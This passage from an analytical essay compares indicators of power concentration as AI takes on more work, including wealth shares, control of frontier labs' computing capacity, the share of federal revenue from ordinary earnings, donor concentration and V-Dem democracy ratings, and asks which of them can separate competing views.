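The tax figures are also misleading. Ordinary people in the closed country do 70 percent of the consuming, so they pay 70 percent of the tax, but they pay it with money the government gave them. If the government stopped the payments, it would save more than it lost in tax. Only the row for taxes on people's own earnings shows that the government doesn't depend on them for revenue.

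The donation figure would make power look less concentrated than it is, because owners who already choose the candidates have no reason to give them money. A few years earlier, while elections were still contested, the largest donors might have supplied nearly all the money.

### What wealth shares leave out

The Federal Reserve publishes good quarterly estimates of the richest households' share of wealth, but that share is only loosely related to political power.

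Kenworthy thinks money in politics has diminishing returns, so by the late 1970s rich Americans may already have had about as much influence as money could buy. Martin Gilens found that the gap in influence between high-income Americans and everyone else was small under Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s, larger under Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, and smaller again under George W. Bush, although income inequality had been rising since the late 1970s. Kenworthy notes that the richest 1 percent paid a slightly higher share of their income in federal tax in the 2010s than in the 1980s. He also finds that the gap in influence is about as large in rich democracies with fairly equal incomes as in those with less equal incomes.

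*Poor and powerless* (2018) uses data on up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011 and reaches a different conclusion. Where incomes were more unequal, rich people had more political power than poor people and enjoyed stronger civil liberties, and the effect was often strongest in rich democracies. Both findings could be right, because Kenworthy relies mainly on studies of whether policy matches the opinions of people with fairly high incomes, and a few billionaires could gain a great deal of power without changing the results of those studies.

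Many very rich people do little to influence politics with their money. A New York Times analysis, reported in Newser's *A Look at How Billionaires Are Quietly Swaying Elections* (2026), found that about 300 billionaire families supplied 19 percent of federal campaign contributions in 2024. The United States had more than 800 billionaires that year, so many gave little or nothing.

Officials can also hold great power without being rich. Soviet leaders owned almost nothing that produced an income, yet they decided what the country's factories made. If a government today nationalized its AI companies, the top 1 percent's share of wealth would fall while ministers gained control of the technology.

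### Votes and computing capacity

Voting control comes closest to measuring who can decide what an AI company does, but it rarely changes. Page and Brin's votes at Alphabet were about as concentrated before chatbots as they are now, so an indicator based on votes alone would have given no warning of any change in their power. Voting control is more useful when combined with a measure of how much each company can do.

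Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Capacity used (million H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% | Its charitable foundation appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% | Page and Brin hold most of the votes |
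| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% | A trust can choose most of the board |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 16% | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 10% | Elon Musk |

Four people therefore control companies whose labs use about 52 percent of this capacity. The estimates are rough, and the share could be as low as 36 percent or as high as 70 percent if the errors were as large as Epoch AI's ranges allow and all pushed it the same way.

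Companies often don't own the AI chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A renter decides what the chips do during the lease, but the owner can refuse to renew it. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that the Chinese share has been falling.

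In 80,000 Hours' fictional future, the two merging companies would control 60 percent of the capacity that trains and runs American AI. Actual shares are much lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. But computing is already more concentrated than the wider economy, since 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1 percent of the world's income. If AI came to do a large part of the world's work, the economy could become as concentrated as computing is now.

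OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, so even a yearly figure could come too late. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of ownership, but they lag by some months and rely partly on analysts' estimates of which companies bought Nvidia's chips. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its capacity over time.

Chip counts also don't show what the chips are used for. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve its roughly one billion users and the other half for research and training. If a company switched a tenth of its chips from answering homework questions to lobbying legislators, its chip count would stay the same.

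### Who pays for the government

Of all these indicators, the share of government revenue that comes from people's earnings comes closest to measuring economic leverage. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and corporate income taxes supplied less than a tenth. The first figure overstates what ordinary people contribute, because the richest 1 percent pay about two fifths of all income tax. Everyone else's income and payroll taxes supply roughly 60 percent of federal revenue.

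This indicator should move fairly early. If AI replaced many workers, payroll tax receipts would drop within months, while politicians used to courting working voters might take years to change their habits. The Treasury also publishes its receipts every month. The correction for taxes that people pay out of government benefits matters little while most adults work, but would matter more each year as benefits replaced wages.

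But a government can depend on its people's taxes without giving them a say. China's government relies heavily on taxing what its people produce and buy, yet the country scored 0.04 for liberal democracy in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall in a government's dependence on such taxes would be a sign that citizens were losing one source of power, but high dependence is little reassurance where they have no others.

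### Who gives the money

Political donations in the United States are highly concentrated. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports an OpenSecrets analysis in which 1 percent of donors gave 98 percent of donations to outside groups, and 100 people accounted for 64 percent of the spending. Kenworthy reports that the top 0.01 percent of donors gave 10 percent of all campaign contributions in the early 1980s and 50 percent in 2024.

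The trend is clear, but what it shows about the concentration of power depends on whether the donors want the same thing. If 100 people supply most of the money and split it evenly between two parties, their influence partly cancels out. According to Kenworthy, Democrats and their supporters have roughly kept pace with Republicans in campaign spending since the late 1990s. But in 2026, 14 of the 20 largest donors and donor groups gave only or almost only to the Republican side.

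Changes in who the large donors are may be more revealing than their total. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) compares the 40 largest donors in each midterm election since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which opened the way to unlimited outside spending. Cryptocurrency has surged on the list, and labour unions have disappeared from it. Unions are one of the few ways people without fortunes can put large sums into politics, so their disappearance suggests a loss of organized influence that a count of billionaires would not show.

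According to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026), the four main super PACs working on congressional races received $197.7 million between January 2025 and June 2026 from allied groups that don't disclose their donors.

Another possible measure is the number of rich people in political office. Fortune (2026) reports Oxfam's estimate that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than other people to hold office. Billionaires are so rare that a modest number of officeholders can produce such a ratio, and it doesn't count those who fund other people's campaigns.

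### Asking experts directly

The most direct measure of concentrated power on this list comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which asks country experts how far political power depends on wealth and income. WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position* describes the scale they use, which runs from 0, where wealthy people have a virtual monopoly on power, to 4, where they have no more power than anyone else.

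V-Dem's data are also slow to show changes, because V-Dem rates each country as it stood on 31 December and publishes the results the following March. Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* (2026) is next due for an update in March 2027, so a change in January 2026 will take 14 months to appear. Experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, which can add another delay. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, but the country did not appear on V-Dem's list of countries becoming less democratic until the *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

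The wealth rating is easy to confuse with V-Dem's broader indices. Our World in Data's index combines it with ratings of power by gender and by social group, so progress for women could hide a growing gap in power between rich and poor. The *Egalitarian democracy index* is worse for this purpose because it also counts equal access to health care and education. Free AI doctors and tutors could raise a country's score while a few people took over its politics.

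Ratings of democracy can capture shifts in power that wealth statistics miss. V-Dem reports that the United States' score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the country's largest one-year fall since 1789. The main causes were weaker checks on the president, weaker legal protections and less media freedom, all of which can happen without anyone getting richer. Other ratings fell much less, so experts can agree that power has shifted but disagree a great deal about how far. According to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, Freedom House lowered the country's score from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

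### Which indicators separate the three views

| Indicator | Latest American figure | Tracks who decides | Warning time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption Gini | 0.314 (2022) | Hardly at all | None | Good, except at the top |
| Richest 1 percent's share of wealth | 32.5% (2026) | Loosely | Some, with false alarms | Good |
| Leading labs' computing capacity under founders' control | 52% (2025) | Closely, if AI does much of the work | Good | Rough estimates |
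| Federal revenue from people outside the richest 1 percent | About 60% (2025) | Through leverage | Good | Good, but needs correcting for benefits |
| Outside-group spending from 100 people | 64% (2026) | Loosely, and only while elections are contested | Good | Some donors are secret |
| V-Dem ratings | 0.57 for liberal democracy (2025) | Directly | Poor | Expert judgement |

A low consumption Gini is compatible with the views of people who think only consumption matters, those who expect ownership to concentrate, and those who fear losing their political say, so it can't be used to distinguish between these views. Three other measures can largely do so: the share of government revenue that comes from people's own earnings, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth, and V-Dem's rating of how political power is distributed by wealth.

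All three views are consistent with the earnings share falling once AI does most of the work, so a fall can mark the start of the period in which they disagree. Until the share has fallen a long way, a steady V-Dem rating is weak evidence against Hadshar, because people still have the leverage she expects them to lose.

After that, Trammell and Patel's argument implies that the richest 1 percent's share of wealth will approach 100 percent unless governments tax capital heavily. If that share stayed near a third without such taxes, that would support ITIF and others who expect competition to spread the gains. If wealth concentrated but V-Dem's rating held steady for ten or twenty years, defenders of the consumption view could fairly say that the fortunes had done little political harm.

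Hadshar's view implies the rating will fall some years after the earnings share does, even while people live well. If the rating fell but wealth did not concentrate, power would probably have passed to officials or to the AI systems advising them, and taxing fortunes would have been the wrong remedy. V-Dem would need an additional question for that case, since its experts could rate rich and poor as equally powerless.

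V-Dem's rating is the most direct of these measures, but it would be the last to change. By the time it fell, people would already have lost much of the leverage they needed to respond, so a government that wanted to prevent that loss would have to act on the earnings share and on who controls computing capacity.
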